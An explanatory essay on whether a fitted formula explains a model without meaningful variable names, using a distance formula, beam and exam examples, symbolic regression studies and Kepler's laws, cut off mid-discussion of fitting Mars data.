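# Formulas and meaningful variables: whether a model can be explained without human-interpretable factors

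## The distance formula with and without the names of its variables

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that turns input numbers into an output. A computer adjusts the procedure, usually over many examples, until its outputs fit, so nobody has to write it by hand. The result may contain billions of adjusted numbers, and no person can tell their combined effect by looking at them. A bank may use such a model to turn a loan application into a credit score, and a hospital may use one to turn an X-ray into a grade of disease. Explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability research are overlapping fields that try to restate what a trained model does in a form people can follow.

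Now and then the restatement comes out very short: an equation of a few terms that gives the same outputs as the model. Its letters may stand for columns in a data file that nobody has labelled. One can hold that the equation already explains the model. One can also hold that nothing has been explained until somebody establishes what the letters refer to. A formula from school physics is enough to set the dispute out. Suppose that a model takes three inputs and that everything it does comes to

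y = x1·x2 + ½·x3·x2²

The letters x1, x2 and x3 are raw variables, which are quantities as the model receives or stores them, with no stated meaning. The brightness of a pixel is also a raw variable, as is the activation of a single neuron (one of the small computing units) in a neural network. The equation is a functional explanation, a statement of how the output depends on the inputs or on variables inside the model. A functional explanation can also be a rule or an algorithm.

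A human-interpretable factor is a quantity that a given audience already has a concept for and can reason with, such as time or body weight. A mapping specifies which raw variable, or combination of raw variables, stands for which factor. Here, x1 is an initial velocity, x2 a time, x3 a constant acceleration and y a distance from the starting point. But a mapping must do more than name each quantity. *The nature of mathematical models* (2025) uses the example of an equation that estimates weight from height, H, where calling H "height" leaves open whose height it is. Likewise, the mapping for x1 must specify which vehicle has that initial velocity and when timing starts.

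Philosophers and psychologists also use "functional explanation" to mean explanation by purpose. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the example of an alarm clock. The mechanistic explanation is that it beeps because a circuit has connected the buzzer to a power source, and the functional explanation is that it beeps because its owner set it to wake her at a certain hour. In AI, Páez takes functional understanding of a model to include both its purpose and how its decisions vary with its inputs. The equation above describes that variation completely but doesn't include a purpose.

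### What the bare formula supports

For the inputs (3, 4, 2), the first term is 3·4 = 12, the second is ½·2·4² = 16, and y is 28. Anyone who can do arithmetic can compute y for any other three numbers without knowing what they measure.

The formula also shows how much each input matters. Starting from y = 28, adding 1 to x1 gives 32, adding 1 to x2 gives 40, and adding 1 to x3 gives 36. For very small changes, calculus gives the exact rates, which are x2 for the first input, x1 + x3·x2 for the second and ½·x2² for the third. At this point they equal 4, 11 and 8. The ranking depends on the values of the inputs. When x2 is below 2, a small change in x1 moves the output more than an equal change in x3, and when x2 is above 2, it moves the output less. The formula can also be used to find the input needed for a given output. For y to reach 40 by changing x1 alone, x1 must be 6.

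The equation can also be checked without knowing what its variables mean. Someone who has fitted it to a neural network can feed new inputs to both and compare the outputs to test whether the equation is a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches what the model computes. Similarly, if a programmer has left the ½ out of the code, the program returns 44 where it should return 28, and a colleague can find the error without knowing what x3 stands for.

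These are real uses, and the bare formula meets at least one well-known standard of transparency. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "simulatability" to mean that a person can step through every calculation of a model in reasonable time. A person can work through the distance formula in ten seconds. The bare formula fails another of his standards, decomposability, which requires every part of the model to have an intuitive explanation and so rules out anonymous inputs.

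Páez thinks that functional understanding is too modest a goal. He criticises methods that change a model's inputs and record how its decisions change, without examining how the model works inside. LIME, a popular tool of this kind, fits a simple approximation around a single decision, and Páez describes its results as functional explanations. He argues that generalisations from such experiments are poorly supported, and that a real answer to "what if things had been different?" requires knowledge of how the model works. He adds that functional explanations are easy to tailor to what users like to hear, and that nobody can use a record of past accuracy to assign blame after a harmful decision.

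This concern applies less to the distance formula than to LIME, because someone who has the whole equation doesn't need to generalise from a few trials and can answer every what-if question about the model exactly. But Páez also worries about dataset shift, in which a pattern that held in past data no longer holds in future data. Knowing all of the model's arithmetic doesn't protect against this, because the shift happens in the world outside the model.

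### What the names add

With the mapping in place the same calculation reads as follows.

| Raw variable | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | initial velocity | 3 m/s |
| x2 | time | 4 s |
| x3 | acceleration | 2 m/s² |
| y | distance | 28 m |

Naming the variables gives them units. Metres per second times seconds gives metres, and so does metres per second squared times seconds squared, so the two terms can be added. Suppose a clerk enters the initial velocity in kilometres per hour, as 10.8 instead of 3. The formula returns 59.2, and nothing in the arithmetic looks wrong. Only a person who knows that x1 is a velocity can ask which units it is in. *Analysing the Competency of Mathematical Modelling in Physics* (2016) makes the general point that most symbols in physics stand for measurements, which have physical properties, rather than bare numbers. The names also give the sensitivities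 a meaning. The figure of 11 for x2 is the vehicle's speed at the fourth second, in metres per second.

The range of validity is a harder matter. A car is travelling at 20 m/s when the driver brakes, and it then loses 5 m/s every second, so x1 = 20 and x3 = −5. The car stops after four seconds.

| Time | Formula | Car |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 30 m |
| 4 s | 40 m | 40 m |
| 6 s | 30 m | 40 m |
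| 8 s | 0 m | 40 m |

According to the formula, the car would roll backwards from the fourth second on and return to its starting point after eight, but brakes can only bring it to a stop. A reader who has only x1, x2 and x3 can't detect this error, because they have no reason to prefer 40 to 30. Knowing that x3 is acceleration isn't quite enough either. If a cart starts up a smooth ramp at 20 m/s and gravity slows it by 5 m/s every second, after six seconds it really is 30 m from where it started, on its way back down. The formula and inputs are the same for the ramp and the road, so the reader must know that x3 is braking on the road to see that 30 is wrong there.

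Physics teachers see the same thing in class. Redish and Kuo (2014), in *Language of physics, language of math*, report on an exam-style question about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The textbook equation sets the energy of the escaping electrons equal to the energy of the light particles minus the energy that binds the electrons to the metal. Students had to say what happens when light that frees no electrons is replaced with light of a longer wavelength, whose particles have even less energy. The correct answer is that there are still no free electrons, but nearly a quarter of the class answered that electrons would now come out, because the right-hand side of the equation had been zero and no longer would be. It would be negative, and physicists know not to use the equation in that case. Textbooks seldom state this condition, but Redish and Kuo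 show that it can be included in the equation as an extra factor that makes the right-hand side zero whenever it would otherwise be negative.

A defender of the bare formula can correct it in the same way for the car. When x3 is negative and x1 positive, they can replace x2 with −x1/x3 wherever x2 is the larger of the two. At six seconds, this replaces 6 with 4 and gives 40 m. The limit can therefore be stated without naming the variables, but someone has to discover it, either from knowledge of brakes or from data on cars that have already stopped. If every row in the data ends before the fourth second, no test on those rows can distinguish the plain formula from the corrected one, which is a small example of dataset shift.

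Knowing what the variables stand for also helps a person use the formula to decide what to do. Anyone can rearrange the equation into x1 = (y − ½·x3·x2²)/x2, which for the first example gives (28 − 16)/4 = 3. This is as mathematically valid as the original, but it makes no sense as a plan of action, because moving a car afterwards can't change the speed at which it set off. Someone who knows the factors can see which quantities a driver can act on and which quantities affect which.

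They may also see that two of the variables don't change independently. Redish and Kuo gave nearly 200 students the definition of an electric field, E = F/q, where F is the force on a small test charge q, and asked what happens to the field when a charge of −3q replaces q. More than half chose −E/3. The field actually stays the same because F is the force on the test charge and changes with it, which the letters alone don't show. The sensitivity of 4 for x1 similarly depends on the assumption that initial velocity can change while braking stays the same, but drivers who go faster may well brake harder.

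In medicine, missing variable names can do more harm. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and so lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care least would have taken that treatment away. A doctor who reads that asthma protects against pneumonia will ask why, but would have no reason to question a negative coefficient on a variable labeled only x7.

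### The names without the formula

Conversely, a reader may know that a model predicts distance from initial velocity, time and acceleration, but not how it combines them. This reader can infer that the distance should be zero at time zero, and that a car that speeds up should get further the longer it travels. But the reader can't work out that doubling the time from 4 s to 8 s raises the distance from 28 m to 88 m. The new distance is between double (56 m) and quadruple (112 m) the old one because the first term doubles, from 12 to 24, while the second quadruples, from 16 to 64.

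Units narrow the gap by requiring the distance to equal velocity times time, multiplied by some function of a single pure number, acceleration times time divided by velocity. For the first example that number is 2·4/3, or about 2.67. A reader who knows the names and a little physics can therefore reduce an unknown function of three quantities to an unknown function of one, which is much easier to search for. That function is one plus half the number, but until somebody measures or derives it, the reader can't calculate the 88 m.

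### One function over different factors

There is another sensible mapping. After four seconds the vehicle is moving at 3 + 2·4 = 11 m/s, so its mean speed is (3 + 11)/2 = 7 m/s, and in 4 s it travels 7·4 = 28 m. This equation, distance equals mean speed times time, has no factor of one half, no squared term and no acceleration, but it agrees with the earlier one for every input. Mean speed is more useful to a traveller who wants to know when they will arrive, while an engineer who designs brakes needs the equation with a separate variable for deceleration.

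There are also versions that serve nobody. Define r1 = x1 + x3 and r2 = x1 − x3. The formula becomes

y = ½·(r1 + r2)·x2 + ¼·(r1 − r2)·x2²

and with r1 = 5, r2 = 1 and x2 = 4 it gives 12 + 16 = 28 once more. As a functional explanation it is as faithful as the original. To read it, however, a person has to undo the mixing first. Someone who knows the factors can even say what is wrong with r1: it adds metres per second to metres per second squared. A car with 3 m/s and 2 m/s² and a car with 2 m/s and 3 m/s² share an r1 of 5. Measure time in minutes and they no longer share it, since the sums become 7,380 and 10,920. No fact about a car should depend on the choice of clock in that way.

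A search program given only numbers can't rule out r1 by fit to the data alone. It might select the equation with fewer terms. The mixed version has four terms when multiplied out, so this rule would favour the version with initial velocity and acceleration, which has two. But mean speed times time has only one term, so a strict preference for fewer terms would leave out acceleration, the factor that the person in the braking car most needs.

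### Stating, discovering, understanding

People who argue over whether a formula explains a model often have different questions in mind. It helps to keep three of them apart.

1. Can someone state the formula without factors?
2. Can someone discover it without factors?
3. Can a given audience understand it without factors?

The formula can be stated without naming its variables, as in the equation at the start. The same equation also fits other subjects. A pump whose flow begins at 3 litres per second and rises by 2 litres per second every second delivers 28 litres in 4 seconds. Whether a formula without its variables' names is still the same formula depends partly on training. Redish and Kuo discuss a puzzle in which the temperature of a metal plate is T(x, y) = k(x² + y²), and the reader must write down T(r, θ). Physicists tend to answer kr², because they take r and θ to be the distance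 and angle of the same point, where the temperature stays the same. Mathematicians tend to answer k(r² + θ²), because they treat the letters as placeholders in a rule to square both and add. The physicist objects that the units don't match: "You can't add r² and θ²!" Redish and Kuo admit that they exaggerate the two characters. *Students' Experience of Cultural Differences Between Mathematics and Physics* (2024) reports that when students were given a version of the puzzle, some gave the physicist's answer and others said they couldn't answer without knowing what the new variables meant.

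Meaningful variable names turn out to help in discovering a formula, but they aren't strictly necessary. The usual method is symbolic regression, which *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes as a search for closed-form expressions directly from data, with accuracy weighed against simplicity. Older programs for it work on columns of numbers and don't need meaningful names. Newer ones use a large language model to propose equations. Because such a model was trained on textbooks, it can make use of the names, and researchers can test how much they help by removing them. *LLM-ACES* (2026) did so with a benchmark of 63 dynamical systems, replacing every meaningful label with x0, x1 and so on. The number of systems recovered exactly fell to 2. The equations found for the others still fitted the data well, with squared errors around a ten-thousandth of the data's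 natural variation.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that factors guide discovery. *A-SR* (2026), which presents another system of this type, warns that familiar equations and their usual variable names probably occur in the text that language models learn from, so a model may recover a famous formula from memory. In that case, removing the names removes the cue for recall. Data without names can also yield structure. In a single test case in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026), with the variables anonymised and the physics removed, simple statistics suggested that the output was a product of powers of the four inputs, which is close to a complete formula.

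The most careful measurement of how much variable names help is for prediction rather than formulas. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, asked five language models to predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets from worked examples, without further training. They scored the results by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than predicting the average. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 over anonymous columns. Names from the right field attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. So the benefit came almost entirely from having each name on the right column. With 100 examples, the gain from correct names shrank to 0.04.

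Ma and colleagues also built tasks in which two inputs had equal values in every example, so that the data could not show which input played which role. The models then relied on the names, and swapping the names reversed the predicted relation. The distance formula has the same problem if x1 and x3 are equal in every row. At (2, 4, 2), for example, the correct formula and the version with x1 and x3 exchanged both give 24. At (3, 4, 2), the correct formula gives 28 and the exchanged version gives 32. A person who knows that one input is a velocity can choose the correct version without this extra row, while someone without the names can do so only with the row.

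What counts as understanding a model depends on who is asking. In *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022) describe two audiences for the same network. AI researchers mostly want to know how its components contribute to the output. Neuroscientists want those components to correspond to things they already study, such as brain areas, and without that correspondence some features will remain uninterpretable to them. Kar and colleagues argue that the two efforts can go on in parallel and independently. In the car example, the AI researchers could be satisfied with the sensitivities of 4, 11 and 8, while the neuroscientists would still need to know what x3 is.

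Even knowing both the formula and the names of its variables doesn't guarantee much understanding. Kuo, Hull and colleagues (2011), in *How students blend conceptual and formal mathematical reasoning in solving physics problems*, interviewed engineering students about a related formula, v = v0 + at, which gives the velocity after a time t. One student, called Alex in the paper, could say in everyday words what each letter stood for, and described the equation as a way to calculate one quantity from the others. Another, Pat, read it as a whole, as the starting velocity plus the velocity that the acceleration adds. The interviewers asked how the speeds of two balls would differ after five seconds if one was thrown down from a balcony at 2 m/s and the other was dropped at the same moment. Alex calculated speeds of 52 and 50 m/s and subtracted. Pat saw that both balls gain the same amount of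 speed, so the difference stays at 2 m/s. Alex knew what the letters meant and got the right answer, but lacked Pat's reading of the equation as a whole. Of the other eleven students, three found such a shortcut, seven didn't, and one case was unclear. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common either way of reading is, and Kuo and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

*Introducing an Instructional Model for Teaching Blended Math-Science Sensemaking* (2023) ranks explanations of F = ma in a similar way, from students who can only report that the numbers match to students who can use the physical mechanism to explain why force is mass multiplied by acceleration.

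Separating these questions makes the positions in the dispute easier to understand. One view is that the formula suffices to explain the model, because the model does arithmetic and the equation gives all of it. On this view, what x3 refers to is a fact about cars rather than the model. This is hard to fault for questions about the model's outputs, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the figure of 30 m.

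On a second view, interpretable factors must come first, because an equation over quantities that nobody has a concept for itself needs explaining. The mixed variables r1 and r2 are evidence for this view. It is quite plausible as a claim about understanding, at least where the audience wants to reason about the world, but it seems too strong as a claim about discovery, because a search over unnamed columns can sometimes find the equation before anyone has named the variables.

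The remaining view is that an explanation needs both the formula and the meaning of its variables, in either order. *Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), a paper on language models in chemical engineering, comes close to this view when it lists what a person draws on to explain an equation: details of the variables, the background and derivation, and where the equation succeeds and fails. The distance formula alone supplies none of these. But this view has trouble with cases where only one half is available and the other may never be found. An engineer who has only y = x1·x2 + ½·x3·x2² can already notice that a colleague's code leaves out the ½, so it would be odd to say that nothing has been explained to her.

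## One equation for a loaded beam and for exam revision

The distance formula also describes a pump, and both readings make sense. In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (2025), Rowan and Doostan, aerospace engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder, use one equation for a loaded beam and for exam revision, and it makes sense for one but may not for the other. Their field, scientific machine learning, fits models to data from physical systems. Many researchers in it call an equation interpretable because it is sparse, meaning that it has few terms, but Rowan and Doostan think this is a mistake.

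In their thought experiment, an engineer fixes one end of an elastic beam, applies a force F to the free end and records how far that end moves, u. A regression on the measurements gives

u = λ1·F − λ2·F²

where λ1 and λ2 are positive numbers fitted to the data. A specialist in solid mechanics will recognise both terms. λ1·F is linear elasticity, in which twice the force produces twice the displacement. Subtracting λ2·F² makes each further newton move the end by less, which the specialist reads as geometric stiffening, an effect of the beam's changed shape once it has bent a long way.

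Rowan and Doostan then keep the equation but change what the variables represent. F becomes the number of hours a student revises for an exam, and u becomes the student's performance relative to the mean. The two readings below use λ1 = 2 and λ2 = 0.1.

| F | u | End of the beam (F in newtons) | Exam mark (F in hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | moves 7.5 mm | 7.5 above the mean |
| 10 | 10 | moves 10 mm | 10 above the mean |
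| 15 | 7.5 | moves 7.5 mm | 7.5 above the mean |
| 20 | 0 | doesn't move | at the mean |
| 25 | −12.5 | moves 12.5 mm against the force | 12.5 below the mean |

The curve turns at F = λ1/(2λ2) = 10. An engineer will reject everything past that point, because pushing harder on a beam doesn't straighten it. A teacher might believe the same numbers. Students who revise for 15 hours may be too tired to do well, or weaker students may revise for longer, and the equation fits both explanations. If tiredness is the cause, the teacher should tell students to stop at ten hours, but that advice won't help if the curve turns because weaker students revise for longer.

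The teacher can still check the formula against what its variables mean. According to the formula, a student who does no revision gets an average mark, and everyone who revises for up to 20 hours gets at least that. If the mean is that of the class in the data, the values of u must average zero, so either some students revised for more than 20 hours or the equation fits badly. For the beam, zero displacement at zero force is exactly right. Hours and marks are therefore meaningful factors, but the teacher lacks a theory like the engineer's that gives each term a cause.

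Rowan and Doostan also argue that an engineer who can interpret both terms in the beam equation already knew about elasticity and stiffening, so she learns little from the regression that is new to science. It only measures how strong the known effects are.

### A term that nobody recognises

Their next example is a substance that moves through a system with one spatial dimension, such as a dye in a long pipe of water. Its concentration c depends on the position x and the time t. A regression selects terms from a library, which is a list of candidates that the researcher has drawn up, and returns

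∂c/∂t + λ1·∂c/∂x − λ2·∂²c/∂x² − λ3·c + λ4·|∂c/∂x|·c = 0

Here ∂c/∂t is the rate at which the concentration at one place changes, ∂c/∂x is its slope along the pipe, and ∂²c/∂x² is the rate at which that slope changes. Specialists recognize the terms with λ1, λ2 and λ3 as advection (the flow carries the dye along), diffusion (the dye spreads out) and reaction (a chemical process produces or uses up dye in proportion to the amount present). Rowan and Doostan put a question mark under the term with λ4.

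Every variable in the unfamiliar term has a name, and a reader can say what the term does. If λ4 is 0.1, the concentration is 10 and the slope is 2 or −2, the term lowers the concentration by 2 per unit of time. It has no effect where the concentration is level. A chemist could test this by comparing a stretch of pipe where the concentration is level with one where it changes steeply. But nobody can say why dye should disappear faster in the steep stretch. Human-interpretable factors alone don't provide a mechanism, even in a short equation that predicts well.

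Rowan and Doostan argue that if researchers must know in advance which terms are meaningful, they can never discover a new one. This is their reply to the possible objection that the term is unfamiliar because it is unphysical, and that a sensible researcher would delete it.

The opposite case comes from a published model of a material that deforms a long way and springs back. A sparse neural network produced this formula:

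Ψ = 0.398·J + 3.095·log[(1 + e^(−1.356·I2))^1.314 · (e^(0.755·I1) + 1)^0.515 · (e^(0.135·I1 − 0.319·I2 − 0.329·J) + 1)^1.874 + 1] − 6.686

J is the ratio of the deformed volume to the original one, and I1 and I2 are standard measures of deformation. Rowan and Doostan admit that nobody can tell how the material behaves by looking at the equation. They still call it interpretable, because an engineer knows that Ψ is the density of the energy stored in the deformed material.

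That knowledge lets a reader check the formula. An undeformed material, for which I1 and I2 are both 3 and J is 1, should store no energy. The formula gives −0.005 for these values, which is zero apart from rounding. The −6.686 at the end would look arbitrary to a reader who didn't know that the energy has to start from zero.

Rowan and Doostan go further and claim that Ψ would be just as interpretable if an ordinary neural network computed it without a short formula. This is harder to accept. The pneumonia model that Lipton describes also has an output everyone can name, the risk of death, but knowing this didn't reveal that the model had learned to treat asthma as protective. Rowan and Doostan could answer that stored energy, unlike that risk score, has a fixed place in a larger theory, which engineers can use to calculate the forces in a material. That explains why engineers want Ψ, but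 not why this material's Ψ has this shape.

### Sixteen papers and a definition

Rowan and Doostan examined what their colleagues mean by "interpretable" in work on symbolic regression and on equation discovery, which looks for the differential equations that govern a system. They sorted 16 works by three senses of the word, and a work could use more than one.

| Sense | What it requires | Works (of 16) |
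|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | a compact expression made of familiar functions | 16 |
| Transparency | an analyst can easily infer the behaviour over a wide range of inputs | 8 |
| Mechanism | an understanding of the expression's physical meaning | 2 |

Seven of the works rely on sparsity alone. One of the two that mention mechanism ensured it in advance by including only terms with a known physical meaning in the library. The counts depend on Rowan and Doostan's judgement, because most of these works never define interpretability. The original paper on SINDy, a widely used method for finding sparse equations, doesn't discuss interpretability explicitly, and Rowan and Doostan marked it as relying on sparsity based on a comparison with Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

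Rowan and Doostan define a learned model as interpretable, regardless of its number of terms, if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles or if it is an empirical component of a model they can derive this way. An empirical component is a part that has to come from measurement, such as Newton's gravitational constant. Advection meets the definition because it follows from the conservation of mass, and the strain-energy formula meets it as an empirical component. The unfamiliar term does not meet it, at least until somebody finds a derivation.

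### Where the definition runs out

Basic principles can't meet this definition, since there is nothing more basic to derive them from. A newly discovered fundamental law would therefore be uninterpretable. Rowan and Doostan accept this and conclude that interpretable equation discovery belongs to what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called normal science, work on narrow problems within an accepted theory. They say that for concepts such as force and energy, a hard-earned sense of familiarity takes the place of interpretation.

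This is a fair description of physics, but it weakens Rowan and Doostan's case against the unfamiliar term. If familiarity is enough for force, it could be enough for |∂c/∂x|·c once people have measured the effect in many pipes and learned when to expect it. Rowan and Doostan even accept that scientists may come to treat neural networks as basic objects of understanding, though they know of no research community that does so now.

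The definition also assumes a trained scientist as its audience, so whether a model counts as interpretable depends on that scientist's training. An engineer may treat the laws of thermodynamics as basic, while a statistical physicist derives them from more fundamental principles. The same physicist may find a strain energy fitted to data uninterpretable, because in principle one could derive it from the material's molecular structure. The teacher's formula can never qualify, because exam marks don't follow from the conservation of mass, momentum or energy. Rowan and Doostan limit the definition to the physical sciences and regard safety and trust as questions about how people apply science, so a doctor or a farmer with a learned formula needs some other standard.

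Rowan and Doostan still see some value in sparsity. Suppose that nobody yet knew about advection or diffusion, and that a three-term equation and a deep neural network described the dye equally well. Neither would be interpretable by their definition, but they would prefer the equation because someone might later derive those three terms from physical principles. There is little hope of deriving a network's long chain of functions that way. They write that sparsity "leaves the door open for future interpretation". Scientists used the gas laws, which are short equations, for decades before they could explain them by the motion of molecules. Rowan and Doostan doubt that sparsity helps with empirical components, which nobody expects to derive.

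*From inverse problems to neural operators* (Rowan, 2026) gives the form of an equation more weight. Rowan generated data from a known equation for how mixed substances separate, and fitted several kinds of model to it. One was a sparse regression with nine candidate terms, four of which were in the true equation. Another used a neural network in place of the terms. Both could fit the training data, but outside its range the regression stayed accurate while the network soon went wrong. Rowan concludes that a model can only generalise if its mathematical form matches that of the system, and that the parameters of such a model describe mechanisms, but concedes that it isn't clear how to prove this. The test also suited the regression, because the true equation was short and all of its terms were among the candidates. Somebody who understands the system has to choose the candidate terms, so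 in this method the terms already have a meaning before the formula is found.

### The case for formulas

Researchers in symbolic regression often use a simpler standard. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, call a model interpretable if people can trace the relationship between its input and output succinctly, and they think models expressed as equations meet this standard. Their example is the force between two electric charges, q1 and q2, at a distance r. A linear model, F = θ0 + θ1·q1 + θ2·q2 + θ3·r, is interpretable in their view even though it is probably inaccurate, because a negative θ3 shows that the predicted force falls as the distance grows. A neural network would predict the force well, but nobody could see how it did so. An ideal symbolic regression would return Coulomb's law, k·q1·q2/r², which shows that doubling the distance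 cuts the force to a quarter.

Makke and Chawla can consistently call a wrong equation interpretable because they want to know what the model does, and the linear equation describes this completely, however charges behave. Rowan and Doostan want to know why the world behaves as it does. The two pairs disagree partly because they use "interpretable" for different aims. But every letter in the Coulomb example already has a meaning, so the example can't show that an equation would be enough if its letters had none.

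*Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) also points out that a formula fitted directly to data is faithful because it is the predictive model itself, not an approximation of another model. According to *Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025), specialists can inspect, test and refine such formulas using their knowledge of the subject. The engineer does this when she rejects the beam equation above 10 newtons, and Rowan and Doostan agree that the error might have been missed with a black-box model. *Explainable AI* (2026) still holds that the small number of parameters in sparse models contributes directly to their interpretability.

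*From Observation to Insight* (2026) notes that many distinct equations can fit the same data, so the data may not be enough to determine which formula is right. Suppose the engineer tests the beam only up to 2 newtons. Over that range, u = 2F/(1 + 0.05F) and u = 2F − 0.1F² differ by less than 0.04 mm, too little for a rough measurement to detect. At 20 newtons, the first formula gives 20 mm and the second gives 0. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* warns that tiny changes in the data can also produce a different formula. An engineer who interprets a term as a physical mechanism may therefore be explaining a term that appeared only by chance in that sample.

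In *DeepPySR*, Chen, Vinsen and colleagues (2026) extend the defence to medicine and education, where they want models that people can audit, defend in law and understand without training in machine learning. They offer symbolic regression as a "glass-box" method, and say their heart disease formula fits on a reference card and each of its variables has a documented clinical rationale.

They also fitted a formula to real exam results, for 395 students of mathematics. It predicts that a student's final grade will equal G2, the grade from the previous term, as long as

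absences + sin(0.41·studytime − 0.41·G2 + sin(reason·(traveltime + higher + Pstatus))) + 0.66 > 0

and otherwise it predicts zero. The formula is accurate, with an R² of 0.943, and all of its variables have names. Because study time sits inside a sine, more study can push the condition either way. If absences are a plain count, one absence is enough to satisfy the condition, since a sine is never below −1. The formula can therefore replace a student's earlier grade with a zero only if that student never missed a class. The arithmetic reveals this pattern, and the names show that it is strange. Perhaps students who had left the course had no absences on record, but someone would have to check. As for the sine of a "reason" code multiplied by travel time and two other codes, it could carry the same question mark as the unfamiliar term in the pipe.

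Their body-fat formula has a similar problem. It includes a sine in which neck circumference is multiplied by 738.74. If the neck is measured in centimetres, a difference of less than a tenth of a millimetre takes this sine through a full cycle, and no tape measure is that precise. Chen and colleagues note that neck circumference also appears in published models of body fat, which supports including the variable but not using it this way.

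### A formula too long to print

*Exploring the Potential of Symbolic Regression in Precision Livestock Farming* (Mayrhuber, Oczak and colleagues, 2026) looks for formulas that predict when a sow will give birth, and the formulas it finds fit on a page. Farmers put sows in crates around that time to keep them from crushing their piglets, but crating them too early causes stress. The researchers condensed data from movement sensors in the ear tags of 180 sows into six averages of activity.

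The formula found by symbolic regression had an average error of 9.28 hours on the 36 sows held back for testing. The next best method had an error of 12.45 hours, a neural network 17.28 and linear regression 18.04. This lead may be unreliable, because the formula's error on the training sows was 19.57 hours. Models usually do better on their training data, so the test sows may have been unusually easy to predict.

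The winning formula has 2,917 nodes, where a node is a single operation, variable or number. The distance formula has 11, counting x2² as x2·x2. Mayrhuber and colleagues left the winning formula out of their paper because it was too complex to display efficiently. At one second per node, a person would need about 49 minutes to calculate one prediction, and the system makes a new one every 90 minutes.

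The paper instead prints a smaller formula to show what such models look like. It simplifies to

minutes left = 4683.5 − 1880·(recent activity / earlier activity)

where recent activity is the average over the last 24 hours and earlier activity is the average before that. A sow that moves as much as usual has about 47 hours to go, and one that moves twice as much has about 15. A farmer can follow this, since sows become restless when they build a nest before giving birth. The farmer can also see where it fails, because at two and a half times the usual activity the birth should already have happened. But this formula performs significantly worse than the long one.

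Being an equation isn't enough to make a model interpretable, although Mayrhuber and colleagues describe symbolic regression as naturally interpretable for that reason. A neural network can be written as an equation too, as Makke and Chawla do in their review. Meaningful inputs aren't enough either, since the long formula is a complete functional explanation over ordinary measures of activity and is still unreadable. Mayrhuber and colleagues acknowledge that, for now, the interpretability of such methods mostly benefits machine learning experts, and they plan to make the methods easier for veterinarians to use.

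## Kepler's laws before and after Newton's concept of force

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619. Astronomers could use them to predict where the planets would be, but nobody could explain why planets move that way until Isaac Newton did in 1687. Every variable in Kepler's laws, such as distance, angle or time, already had a meaning. Astronomers lacked a further factor, force, which doesn't appear in the laws.

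According to the first law, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of its two focal points. The second law is that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps over equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves fastest when it is closest to the Sun. The third compares planets with each other. The square of a planet's orbital period, T, is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun, r (strictly, half the length of the ellipse). With T in years and r in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's average distance from the Sun), this becomes

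T² = r³

For Mars, r is 1.524 AU and T is 1.881 years, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² come to 3.54. An astronomer can also use the law to predict that any undiscovered planet at 4 AU would take 8 years to orbit the Sun.

### From periods to accelerations

The step to Newton is short if the orbit is a circle. Let ω be the angle that the planet covers per unit of time, which is 2π/T. By the third law r³/T² is the same for every planet, and multiplying it by 4π² gives another constant:

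r³ω² = c

So far this is only Kepler's law in different letters. The new idea is acceleration. A planet that circles at constant speed still accelerates, because its direction changes. Its speed is rω, and its direction turns through the angle ω in each unit of time, so its velocity changes at a rate of rω times ω. The acceleration points towards the Sun, and its size is

a = rω²

Kepler's equation already contains this combination, because r³ω² = r²·(rω²). Replacing rω² with a gives r²·a = c, or

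a = c/r²

At twice the distance, the acceleration is a quarter as large. Mars's acceleration is 0.431 times the Earth's, whether calculated from its distance and period (1.524/1.881²) or from its distance alone (1/1.524²). The two results must agree because one equation can be derived from the other using only algebra and a definition.

The new equation applies to more things. An apple falling from a tree has no orbital period, but it does have an acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The Moon is about 384,000 km away and orbits the Earth every 27.3 days, so its acceleration, rω², is 0.0027 m/s². It is also about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and 9.81/60² is also 0.0027, so the same law covers both.

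Newton connected acceleration to force through F = ma, which also gave the constant c a meaning. Jupiter's moons obey a third law too, but with a different constant. Io orbits Jupiter at a distance of 422,000 km every 1.77 days, so its r³/T² is about 1/1,050 in the units used above, in which the planets' value is 1. Kepler's laws don't explain this second constant, so it has to be looked up. In Newton's theory the constant is proportional to the mass at the centre, so Jupiter has about 1/1,050 of the Sun's mass. The theory also corrects the third law slightly, because a planet pulls on the Sun. Jupiter's own r³/T² should be about 0.1% higher than that of a very light planet.

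Scientists in Kepler's time already used the word "force", but they connected it to the wrong quantity. *From Kepler to Newton* (Li, Ji and Zhang, 2022) points out that they thought force caused speed, and that Kepler tried to explain Mars's changing distance from the Sun by magnetic attraction and repulsion.

### A program with Kepler's data

Li and colleagues wanted to see how much of this history a computer could repeat. They took 28 positions of Mars, dated between 1582 and 1595, from Kepler's *Astronomia Nova*. Each position consists of an angle and a distance measured from the Sun. Kepler had calculated the positions largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, so the decision to put the Sun at the centre was already in the data.

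They fitted a small neural network that predicts the distance from the angle, used it to generate 1,000 more points, and ran symbolic regression on those. From a list of candidates of increasing length they chose

r = 1.51033/(1 + 0.0927177·cos(θ + 0.544536))

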